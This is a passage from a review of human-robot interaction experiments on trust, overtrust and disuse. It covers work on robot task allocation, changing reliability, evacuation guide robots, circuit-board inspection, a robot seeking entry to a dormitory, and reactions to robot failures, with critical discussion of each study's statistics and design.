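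Together, the two papers suggest that people may prefer the arrangement that leaves them least aware of their team's work. In the 2015 paper, participants most wanted the robot to assign the jobs, and in the 2017 paper, those whose robot assigned the jobs made the most errors about what the team was doing and had done. Gombolay and colleagues also cite work by four other groups as evidence that people usually want robots to have more autonomy. However, the researchers measured preference and awareness in different people. No one in either experiment had to rebuild a schedule after the robot dropped out, and people who had done so might value awareness more.

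The combination matters for a company considering removing a supervisor, because co-workers can't easily catch failures in work they aren't following. If staff like the arrangement that leaves them uninformed, a satisfaction survey won't reveal the problem. Managers would have to test what people know, for instance by occasionally stopping a shift and asking who is doing what.

Gombolay and colleagues now recommend that a person keep the main authority if people are likely to have to step in, or if doing so badly would have serious consequences. Otherwise they think the robot can safely take it. Their 2015 timings allow a rough calculation of how often schedules can break down before robot planning stops saving time. If people who have lost track need ten extra minutes (an invented figure) to recover from a breakdown, and robot planning saves 347 seconds each time, it saves time overall unless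 more than 58% of schedules break down. If the team already has a good plan to reuse and the robot saves only 62 seconds, the threshold is about 10%. On time alone, robot control is easy to justify even with a fairly poor robot, but it is harder to justify if a late or clumsy recovery could injure somebody.

### When the robot becomes unreliable

The Lego robot's planning software worked throughout, so handing it control was usually a sensible choice. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied what people do when a robot becomes less reliable. Their participants drove a real robot through a slalom course and could switch between full autonomy and a shared mode, in which the robot only assisted. Extra tasks kept them busy enough to need the autonomy. The researchers lowered the autonomous mode's reliability early, midway or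 late in the run. After each wrong turn, a recorded voice gave the total so far and the penalty.

The drops changed how much people trusted the robot, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. But in a regression analysis, trust was more strongly linked to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. That is a poor basis for calibrated trust, because a driver who is driving well may keep trusting a robot that is getting worse.

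*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports that Desai's participants took longer to return to autonomy after the robot recovered than they had taken to leave it. In real use, a delay like this would mean that operators briefly under-use autonomy after each period of poor performance.

Researchers have found the effect of early drops in reliability harder to measure than the effect of later ones. Most studies measure trust once, at the end of a run. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) also measured it during the run. Early drops reduced trust in the robot, but the loss did not show up in the usual questionnaire at the end. Trust also had inertia, meaning that it changed more slowly than the robot's behaviour. By the end of a run with an early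 drop, the robot has been working well for some time, and people's answers give more weight to recent events. A company that surveys its staff at the end of a shift could miss a bad first hour for the same reason.

It is less clear whether people react faster or slower when reliability drops early in a run. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the 2012 data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and found conflicting results. They report that people took twice as long to switch away from autonomy when reliability dropped in the middle of a run as when it dropped early. But among switches that followed a warning about a wrong turn, the delay was longest when the drop came early. The two results use different measures, and the second deserves less weight because it is based on at most 39 switches.

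Warnings preceded only 39 of the 400 mode switches. Drivers who let more warnings build up before switching were also slower to respond to the latest one. They reported lower trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.40), yet they spent more of the run in full autonomy (+0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these drivers could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way to drive. Causation may also run the other way, because drivers who stay in a failing autonomous mode will make more wrong turns and hear more warnings.

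### Showing the robot's confidence

The 2013 experiment also tested whether a robot could help by showing how confident it was. *Designing Robots for Humans*, lecture slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, lists 12 participants who drove without this feedback and 16 who drove with it, split between two kinds of display. Drivers with feedback divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, but their trust was no different.

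Information about a robot's confidence changes what people do with it but not how much they trust it. This is probably because the decision to take over depends on the current situation, while trust is an overall judgement of the robot that changes slowly. When the display shows low confidence, the driver can take over for one difficult stretch without thinking any worse of the robot in general. In Lee and See's terms, feedback may improve the resolution of people's reliance while leaving their average level of trust unchanged.

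The evidence that trust stayed the same is weak, though. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The drivers without feedback were also older, with a mean age of 37, compared with 22 for those with feedback. The research project's summary on Grantome, a website that collects grant records, states that status feedback can improve trust. The sources agree that feedback adds to the operator's workload, and Yanco recommends giving it only when the robot is failing.

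The benefit also depends on someone seeing the display and being able to take the controls, as Desai's drivers could. Without a supervisor, the display would protect people less unless it reached a remote assistant in time.

The same project summary reports that reducing operators' situation awareness increased their trust in the robot. This fits well with the Lego experiments, although it comes from a different group using a different robot and task. People who see less of what a robot does see fewer of its mistakes, so they have less reason to doubt it. If that holds outside the laboratory, staff could trust a robot more after the supervisor leaves simply because nobody is watching it closely any more, which could lead to misuse even if the robot itself has not changed.

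### When the robot can take control

Desai's drivers decided when to use the robot's autonomy. In mixed-initiative control, the robot can also decide. Chiou and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a simulated disaster. Twenty students and staff at the University of Birmingham drove a wheeled robot through a search area to a victim and back, five times each. They could steer with a joystick or click a point on a map and let the robot drive itself there. Ten of them had sole control over switching between these modes, while the other ten shared that control with the robot.

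The robot's software compared the robot's actual speed towards the goal with the speed an ideal planner would predict, and changed the mode if the gap suggested that the current one was working badly. The researchers had tuned this rule to match what earlier operators did to improve their performance. To make each trial harder for both the robot and the driver, they disrupted the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds. For another 30 seconds, they made the driver compare pairs of rotated shapes and told the driver to put this ahead of driving.

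Drivers who shared control with the robot gave it a mean trust score of 4.71 out of 5, against 4.39 from drivers with sole control, but the difference was not statistically significant. Between the first and last trials, the shared-control group's trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9, their confidence in themselves from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other from 4.15 to 4.8. None of these measures rose significantly in the sole-control group.

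Chiou and colleagues take this as evidence that people learn to trust a robot that can take control, but the comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks. Confidence and understanding also rose among drivers with sole control, by 0.55 and 0.45 points, and with ten people in each group the researchers could easily have missed a real change. They also did not test whether the growth in one group was significantly larger than in the other. The high scores leave little room to detect overtrust, because someone who already answers 4.9 out of 5 can hardly give a less deserving robot a higher score.

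People's behaviour is more informative than their self-reports. Drivers let the robot drive itself 77% of the time when it could also switch modes and 80% when only they could, so giving the robot the power to take over did not lead people to use its autonomy more. In the shared group, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other best switched modes less often and finished faster. That understanding may have helped them leave the robot alone when it was doing well, or they may have felt it more strongly afterwards because their runs had gone smoothly.

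Whenever the mode changed, the interface alerted these drivers with the alarm that signals an autopilot disconnecting, a voice naming the new mode, and a notice on the screen. Without these alerts, a driver who didn't know that the robot had handed back control might have let it drift. People near an unattended robot usually get less warning of what it is about to do.

Sharing control also creates disputes. In an earlier paper, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested their switching software in a simulator and found that conflict between the operator and the software over control was the main factor affecting the results. If an operator slows down to look for a victim, for instance, the software may treat the lost speed as a failure and take over, and the operator then has to take control back. The researchers suggest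 giving the software more information about the task, the surroundings and the operator's intentions. Removing the operator would end such disputes, but in this example only the operator knew why the robot had slowed down.

### Less authority is not the same as no supervisor

None of these experiments compared a robot that had a supervisor with the same robot after the supervisor had left.

| Experiment | What changed | What the people still did |
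|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues, 2015 | Who assigned the jobs | Fetched and built beside the robot |
| Gombolay and colleagues, 2017 | Who assigned the jobs | The same, until the experimenter stopped the work |
| Desai and colleagues, 2012 | When the robot became unreliable | Drove it and chose the mode |
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | Reliability, and feedback on confidence | Drove it and chose the mode |
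| Chiou and colleagues, 2021 | Whether the robot could also choose the mode | Drove it and could overrule its choice |

The Lego experiments come closest to an unsupervised team, because participants had their own work to do and nobody had asked them to watch for the robot's mistakes. But that was true under all three arrangements, and the robot always fetched its kits without human control. The researchers removed people's authority to plan, which a supervisor may have, but didn't test what happens when nobody watches the robot or can stop it. Gombolay and colleagues add that robot control may have made the robot look like the team's supervisor. That role reversal has its own effects, since people may hesitate to question whoever assigns the work. Desai's and Chiou's participants were operators throughout, with a duty to intervene, so their results describe how supervisors use a semi-autonomous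 robot.

A more direct experiment would give several teams the same imperfect robot. Some teams would have a supervisor, some would know that they had none, and some would wrongly believe that they had one. The researchers would count the failures that nobody caught in time. Comparing these counts would show how much protection the supervisor gives and how much of it co-workers replace when they know that nobody is supervising.

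Gombolay's participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with the robot and had no reason to fear that it would take their jobs. A factory worker who has that fear might object to a robot assigning the work, or might want to keep the planning because it is the most interesting part of the day. The sessions were also too short to show the loss of skills that Bainbridge expected in operators, which would take months or years.

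Rare failures are the hardest to study this way. Even if the PR2 had done all 16 jobs in all 72 trials of the 2015 experiment, it would have completed only 1,152 jobs. A robot that fails in 0.2% of its jobs would have failed about twice, which is too few to measure how often people notice. Desai and colleagues dealt with this by making failures common, but drivers who meet several failures in one run have good reason to stay alert, unlike someone who has worked beside a robot for a year without seeing it fail.

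## Experiments on people who rely too much on a robot partner

Most people who share a building with a robot have no way to take control of it. But an evacuee can choose whether to follow a robot guide, an inspector whether to check a robot's work, and a resident whether to hold a door for one. Experimenters have put people in each of these positions, and each time many of them relied on the robot when they had good reason not to. Why they did so is less clear, and trust may be only part of the explanation.

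### The robot guide and the fire alarm

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire for people who did not know they were taking part in an emergency study. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The robot led some volunteers straight to the room, but took others into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice.

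While the volunteers read, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through.

The main experiment had 26 participants, half of whom had seen the robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier. All 26 followed it, although the researchers had expected the bad guidance to put people off. Because only 13 people had seen the bad guidance, the share of people who would refuse to follow such a robot could plausibly be as high as one in five, but the result rules out anything near half.

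The robot failed more seriously with the other 16 volunteers. For some, it stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it made its mistake during the emergency, when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All three must have come from the group of 16, though a later account by the same team implies that only two people left that way. Most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not go back the way they had come, but some may have been waiting rather than following.

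According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that only the robot's errors during the emergency persuaded anyone not to follow it. So people reacted when the robot was plainly wrong about the current task, but not when it had been wrong about a similar task a few minutes earlier.

The term "misuse" needs some qualification here, because the robot in the main experiment pointed to a real exit. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, so a robot that can overcome this habit might save lives. It is worrying, though, that volunteers followed the bad guide as readily as the good one, which means that their reliance had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

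Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, also set off a smoke alarm around unsuspecting participants and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, tested alone or in groups, followed it. The high rate of following in 2016 was evidently not due to chance. It is less certain that an earlier mistake makes no difference, since that finding rests on the comparison between the two groups of 13.

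### Why people were less forgiving on a screen

Before the fire-alarm experiment, the same researchers had good evidence that people would abandon a robot after one failure. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited online workers to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot went straight to the exit. A bad one either took a very long route or stopped with no exit in sight, and did the same in both mazes. In one version, participants lost a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, the researchers described the maze as a building in an emergency and said participants would survive only if they got out in time.

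| Among people who used the robot in the first maze | Used it again after good guidance | Used it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at stake | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated survival at stake | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in both versions, but use of the robot fell about as much only in the emergency version. Many of the people who kept using a robot they no longer trusted said they were curious, and others thought it was better than no help. The researchers concluded that the risk of losing small sums of money is a poor substitute for danger in experiments. But the two versions differed in other ways. The emergency robot had arms and a sign, and each emergency round ended after 60 seconds, so people who followed a robot that took 90 seconds to find the exit lost a simulated life.

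In a later simulation that was closer to the real experiment, a robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting, sometimes by a roundabout route, and then an emergency began. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that the roundabout route again made people much less willing to follow the robot. The effect disappeared when the team moved nearly the same scenario into a real building.

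*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), which also used a virtual evacuation, may help explain the gap. It reports the share of participants who followed a robot that either led them all the way to an exit or directed them to another robot further on. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

| What participants had seen | Robot led them to the exit | Robot directed them onward |
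|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The robot in the real corridor stood and pointed, and only 19% of people followed its nearest virtual equivalent after a mistake, so the gap between the real and virtual results is very large. An earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points when it was the only guide, and by at least 33 when a crowd offered another way out. People may avoid a robot that has made a mistake mainly when they can see an alternative. Crowds are a natural alternative because people in emergencies rarely panic and tend to follow others calmly, according to research cited in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020). The volunteers in the smoky corridor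 had no crowd to follow, and Wagner et al. report that many of them never noticed the exit sign.

How the researchers presented the choice may also matter. The online participants had to decide on a screen whether they wanted a robot, which made them think about it. In the corridor, the robot just pointed, and some volunteers may not have realized they were making a choice. This can't explain the whole gap, because in the 2023 experiment the robot offered its help and about 95% of people accepted, compared with at most 75% in the virtual evacuation.

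Wagner et al. also suggest that stress narrows people's attention to the most obvious route. Yet some volunteers said they had seen and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. That would support nearly the opposite explanation, that they followed a doubtful robot because they thought little could happen to them. Both explanations may be true of different people. The researchers couldn't test this by making the danger more real because no ethics board would allow it.

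People will follow a robot's bad directions even when there is no emergency. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), 12 people steered a small robot through a maze of taped arrows on the floor while a screen on the robot recommended each turn. Participants could easily have solved the maze themselves and were paid for speed, yet they followed about 93% of the directions. Among those who got the worst advice right after a good run, all but one followed it into a dead end. Unlike the evacuees, participants had the controls, but they apparently found it easier to let the robot choose the route.

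### Inspectors who looked at the boards but missed the defects

Most people who rely on a robot do so during routine work rather than in emergencies such as fires. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) studied one routine task, checking circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. It tested whether people working with a robot show *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Human pairs sometimes do. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who double-checked a colleague's nearly perfect work checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

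The 42 student participants looked at 320 images of boards containing 96 defects. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. About half the participants worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. They were told to find anything the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda marked every defect on the first 240 boards and missed five on the last 80.

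Of those five, people working alone found 4.2 on average, missing about 15%, while people working with the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%. If these rates held in a factory, defects that the robot missed would cause more than twice as much harm as they would if people checked as carefully as they do when working alone.

None of the researchers' other measures showed this. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, and both sped up with practice from about 19 seconds an image to about 11. They also rated their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the partnered inspectors kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information they needed to spot the assistant's error, but missed the error and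 afterwards did not know what the information had been.

This kind of misuse is hard for a manager to detect. A skipped check leaves a gap in the record, but these inspectors would have complete records and would sincerely believe in their work. Timing them or tracking their eyes would probably not help. A manager could plant defects that the robot is programmed to leave unmarked, but would need about 80 under each arrangement for a good chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 34%.

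The overall results would also hide the problem. People working alone found only about 80% of the 96 defects, missing around 19, while each pair missed fewer than two if the partnered inspector left the robot's correct marks in place. A company would be right to prefer the pair, and would have little reason to check whether the person was paying attention. The loss would become serious if the robot got worse, for instance after a supplier changed a component.

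The evidence for the difference is modest. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would put it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had also predicted that partnered inspectors would search less of each board and spend less time on it, but they did neither. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone or with a partner. Performance did not drop with a robot, though people tended to report less effort.

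It is also unclear whether the cause was social. People working alone met a defect on about one board in four, which kept them in practice at recognizing one. People paired with the robot had gone through 240 boards without finding an unmarked defect, and people tend to miss things they have stopped expecting. A third group could test this by inspecting boards with most of the defects secretly removed and no mention of a partner. If that group also missed about a third of the last five defects, the robot's presence would explain little of the effect.

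Panda's inspection was staged. The robot moved from board to board behind a partition, pausing as if to take photographs, while the experiment's software displayed marks that the researchers had chosen. None of the participants voiced any doubts. Staging the inspection let the researchers choose exactly which defects the robot missed, but a real inspection system might miss the faint or unusual defects that people also find hard to spot. In that case, even an attentive inspector would catch fewer of the defects the robot missed.

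### Letting a robot through a locked door

People sometimes have to decide whether a robot should be in a building at all. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student residences and had it ask passers-by for help getting in. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its words from a short script. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who entered that way. In some encounters, the robot carried a box of cookies and branding for a made-up delivery company, Robot Grub.

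| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave (plain robot) | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter (plain robot) | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter (with cookies) | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made individuals about four times as likely to let the robot in. People who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, but nobody said this of the delivery robot. Few individuals helped the plain robot, but this doesn't show that they were protecting the building. If they had been worried about security, they should have been much more willing to let the robot out than in. Four in ten let it out and three in 16 let it in, a difference that could easily be chance. Some just saw no harm in leaving it where it was.

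In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. They helped it in 13 of those, compared with 29 of the other 57. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may be partly due to how the interviews were conducted. Booth and colleagues asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. People are more likely to list every fear in answer to the first question. Some may also have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked. Even so, a good number of residents could imagine a very serious risk and let it affect their behaviour little or not at all.

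Booth and colleagues count every successful entry by the robot as overtrust, but people are also careless about letting in human strangers, so the robot's success may have less to do with its being a robot than this suggests. They mention a report by US aviation authorities in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment didn't include a person asking for help at the same doors with the same cookies, so it can't show whether residents trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a delivery worker.

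### Trust, manners or the experimenter

Trust may explain these results, but in both the fire-alarm experiment and the one at the Harvard doors, the researchers asked about it afterwards. In the fire-alarm experiment, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. At the Harvard doors, people with more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). Somebody who has just followed a robot through smoke may well conclude that they must have trusted it, and Wagner et al. suspect that this happened.

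The experimenter's authority could explain much of what happened in the corridor. The study had begun with instructions to follow the robot, and some volunteers may have thought they had to follow it again to finish. An experimenter had told some of them the robot was broken, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since they might have taken the breakdown as part of the script. Authority is a poor explanation for the other two experiments, because the Harvard residents didn't know they were in an experiment and the circuit-board inspectors had explicit instructions to look for the robot's mistakes.

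Politeness has a similar problem as an explanation. People may find it awkward to shut a door on a robot that says "please", and a volunteer might follow a guide to avoid seeming rude. However, 13 of 16 individuals at Harvard refused the plain robot, and a box of cookies shouldn't make refusal much ruder. The people behind the partition in the inspection experiment also had no robot to be polite to.

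Diffused responsibility, where each person leaves a problem to somebody else, fits the Harvard groups best. They let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did, in a building with security guards on duty. But being in a group may have affected them in other ways. Many groups laughed, discussed how cool or weird the robot was, and took photographs, and one person let the cookie robot in just to post the video. In the inspection experiment, participants with a partner reported feeling no less responsible than those who worked alone. Each person in the 2016 fire-alarm experiment faced the robot without companions, so they could leave the decision only to the robot.

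None of these explanations covers all three experiments, but in each one people relied heavily on a robot with a believable job. Some evacuees said the lit-up emergency sign had made the robot seem legitimate. Panda had marked 72 defects without a miss before its first failure. That record is much better evidence of competence than a sign or a box of cookies, but the inspectors seem to have treated it as proof that the next board was fine too. People can ask an attendant walking beside a robot what it is doing there, but once the attendant leaves they have to judge by the robot's appearance, which an intruder can copy.

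People can also question the robot. One Harvard student asked it, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that would open the door. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway. A robot that converses through a language model could give a convincing answer, true or false, or could say that it had no card. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each of these answers to see whether people who question the robot act on its reply.

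## Experiments on trust, blame and refusal after a robot fails

People sometimes keep following a robot after it has made a mistake, as the evacuees in the smoky corridor did. But a visible failure can put people off a robot that would have helped them. Desai's drivers could respond by taking the controls, but most co-workers can only ignore the robot, redo its work or refuse to help it. Experimenters have measured some of these reactions, though more often by asking people about the robot than by recording what they do.

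### What drives trust in robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes two extremes in how soldiers have treated robots. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. In 2007, the military sent a combat-support robot called SWORD to Iraq. It worked, but soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

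Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies to find out what usually drives trust. Ten had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. A robot's performance, such as its reliability or rate of false alarms, correlated most strongly with trust (0.34). The correlations were much weaker for characteristics of the people (0.09), the task and surroundings (0.11), and the robot's other attributes, such as its personality and how close it was (0.03).

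A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. The experiments suggest a larger effect, with better-performing robots raising trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person with the better robot would trust it more than about three-quarters of the people with the worse one trust theirs. But this average comes from only two experiments. Eight experiments on robots' attributes found an average effect of 0.47, so appearance and manner may matter more than the correlations suggest.

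The evidence that people's own characteristics hardly affect trust is thin, because it comes from just two experiments, one that found no effect and one that found a large effect. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, confirms that the person, the robot and the context all affect trust, and identifies more influences in each category.

These results are consistent with failures reducing trust, but they provide little evidence about what happens next. Researchers in the 2011 collection almost always measured trust once, with a questionnaire after the interaction, and their participants often had little to lose. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, points out that definitions of trust often require people to make themselves vulnerable, yet researchers often overlook this.

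### A person's mistake and a robot's mistake

Many researchers expect people to lose more trust in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake. According to the *perfect automation schema*, this is because people know that humans get tired and distracted but expect machines to work flawlessly. If this is right, co-workers should be quick to abandon a robot that makes a mistake.

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, tested the prediction at Delft University of Technology. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures from coloured blocks while a teammate told them which block to place where. Half had a human teammate who was working with the researcher, and half had Navel, a humanlike robot. Participants sat back to back with the robot, so they mostly interacted with its voice.

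The first round went well. In the second, the teammate gave a wrong instruction and then admitted it. Before the third, it apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and it then gave correct instructions. Participants rated their trust after each round.

| Mean rating | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
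| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Guo's statistical model estimates that overall trust fell by 1.29 points after the human's mistake and by 0.34 after the robot's. It puts the probability that the robot lost more trust at 0.03%. Participants trusted the robot less than the human from the start, so they had less trust to lose. People who expected a perfect machine should instead have started with high trust in the robot and then felt let down.

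The separate ratings make the result less surprising. An expectation of perfection should show up most clearly in ratings of competence, but these started at nearly the same level for both teammates and fell by similar amounts. Nearly half of the difference in overall trust comes from benevolence, the belief that the teammate cares about one's interests. The robot's benevolence rating rose by more than a point after its mistake. The wrong instruction probably did not make the robot seem kinder, but the robot's admission of the mistake could have, because participants heard it before filling in the questionnaire.

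Almost all the rest comes from willingness to rely on the teammate. Participants were at first more willing to rely on the human, but after one mistake their willingness fell much further for the human than for the robot and ended at practically the same level for both. After the third round, they were again more willing to rely on the human. People can therefore lose less trust in a robot than in a person and still be less willing to rely on the robot.

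The experiment is weak evidence about workplaces. Guo recruited participants through friends and their networks, and the human teammates were Guo's friends or sister, which may have raised the teammates' ratings for benevolence. The teammates also had to pause before answering to match the robot's slow replies. Still, Guo cites an experiment by Alarcon and colleagues in which people lost trust equally in human and robot teammates. Together, the results suggest that the perfect automation schema is not a general rule. It may apply best to machines that people already expect to be nearly perfect, and they may not expect that of a talking robot that explains how to stack blocks.

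### Refusing to help a robot that fails

A robot without a supervisor often depends on whoever is nearby for help. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, studied whether people keep helping after the robot starts to fail. In a simple computer game, 54 participants each worked with a simulated robot to move boxes out of a house. Either could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. The person could carry a medium box alone, but only at a thirtieth of the normal speed. The robot requested help by displaying a red exclamation mark beside its head.

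Everyone played the game twice. For half the participants, the researchers programmed the robot to fail in the second game by breaking eight boxes, delivering four to the wrong place and collecting three out of order. Mean trust in the failing robot dropped from 4.15 to 1.44 out of 5, while trust in the working robot barely changed.

Participants also took longer to help the failing robot. Their mean response time rose from 15 to 30 seconds, while it fell from 12 to 7 seconds in the group whose robot kept working. Response times varied enormously, so a few very slow participants may have inflated the mean. But *Exploring the Effect of Automation Failure on the Human's Trustworthiness* (Bouman, 2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that the median also rose, from about 6 to 16 seconds. Participants with the failing robot also rated themselves as less dependable. Their agreement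 that the robot could depend on them entirely for help fell from 56 to 5 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Other signs of refusal are less certain. Bouman found that people with the failing robot asked it for help less often and carried fewer boxes with it. Neither difference was significant in the published paper, which reanalysed the data with statistical methods less sensitive to extreme values. The difference in response time was only just significant in that analysis (p = 0.04). Hardly anyone deliberately broke boxes to avoid working with the robot, although the game allowed it.

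Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe participants as having become less trustworthy towards the robot, but many may have been trying to win. Six of the robot's eight breakages were among the game's 13 medium and heavy boxes, so helping the robot had almost an even chance of ending in a broken box. Avoiding such a robot is hardly disuse, and the researchers accept that some of the change in behaviour could reflect efficiency.

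It would be more worrying if people kept refusing to help after the robot recovered. The game can't show whether they would, because it ended while the robot was still failing. Desai's drivers were slower to return to a robot's autonomous mode than to leave it, which suggests that people might also be slow to start helping again.

Disuse can reduce exposure to failure when the robot does less work, but it could increase exposure when people are slow to help the robot. If shop staff keep sending out a delivery robot but take twice as long to respond when it gets stuck, each failure lasts longer and may do more harm. This kind of disuse makes a robot that works alone more dangerous, and the company may not notice because the number of deliveries stays the same.

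### Which failures people forgive

People react differently to different kinds of robot failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these reactions with bets instead of a trust questionnaire. They gave 326 online participants $10 each and showed them videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to +5.

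The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of the same failures followed immediately by a success. The table shows the average change in participants' scores between the bets before and after this video.

| What the robot did first | If the video ended there | If the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
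| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | | +1.31 |

Participants lost the most confidence when a robot fumbled or froze, and the least when it smoothly did the wrong thing. Violette and colleagues suggest that people gave the robot partial credit for putting something in the bin. Many also missed the mistake. When the robot threw away the flask instead of the bottle, which stayed on the table, 42% of participants counted it as a success.

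How smoothly a robot moves is a poor guide to how dangerous its failures are. A hospital robot that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine could do far more harm than one that freezes in a corridor, where everyone can see that it has failed. Yet if nurses react as these participants did, they would lose less confidence in the robot that delivered the wrong medicine. People who judge robots by how well they move will tend to under-use clumsy ones and over-rely on graceful ones.

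The differences between the five failures are only suggestive. Their p-value was 0.034, but it rose to 0.068 after correction for three tests. Each failure had about 30 participants or fewer, and the researchers added the stapler and the marker pen only after they saw how many participants had mistaken the flask for a success.

The evidence that later success restores confidence is much stronger. After the first video, all participants saw two successes, and 95% then bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The robot never apologised or explained itself. Participants whose first video had ended in failure were still a little less confident, with a mean of 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else.

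That difference is reasonable. Under a simple statistical rule, someone with no prior opinion can estimate the chance of success as successes plus one, divided by attempts plus two. This gives 60% after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. Betting on the robot is better than tossing a coin in both cases, but three successes justify more confidence. The participants seem to have judged fairly well how often the robot worked, even though they were poor at noticing some of its mistakes.

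### When failures repeat

Ososky and colleagues argued that predictable faults are easier to work with. If so, people should mind a repeated failure less than a new one. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested part of this idea at the University of Melbourne. The 54 participants took turns with a one-armed mobile robot to complete six large tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fit together to make a shape.

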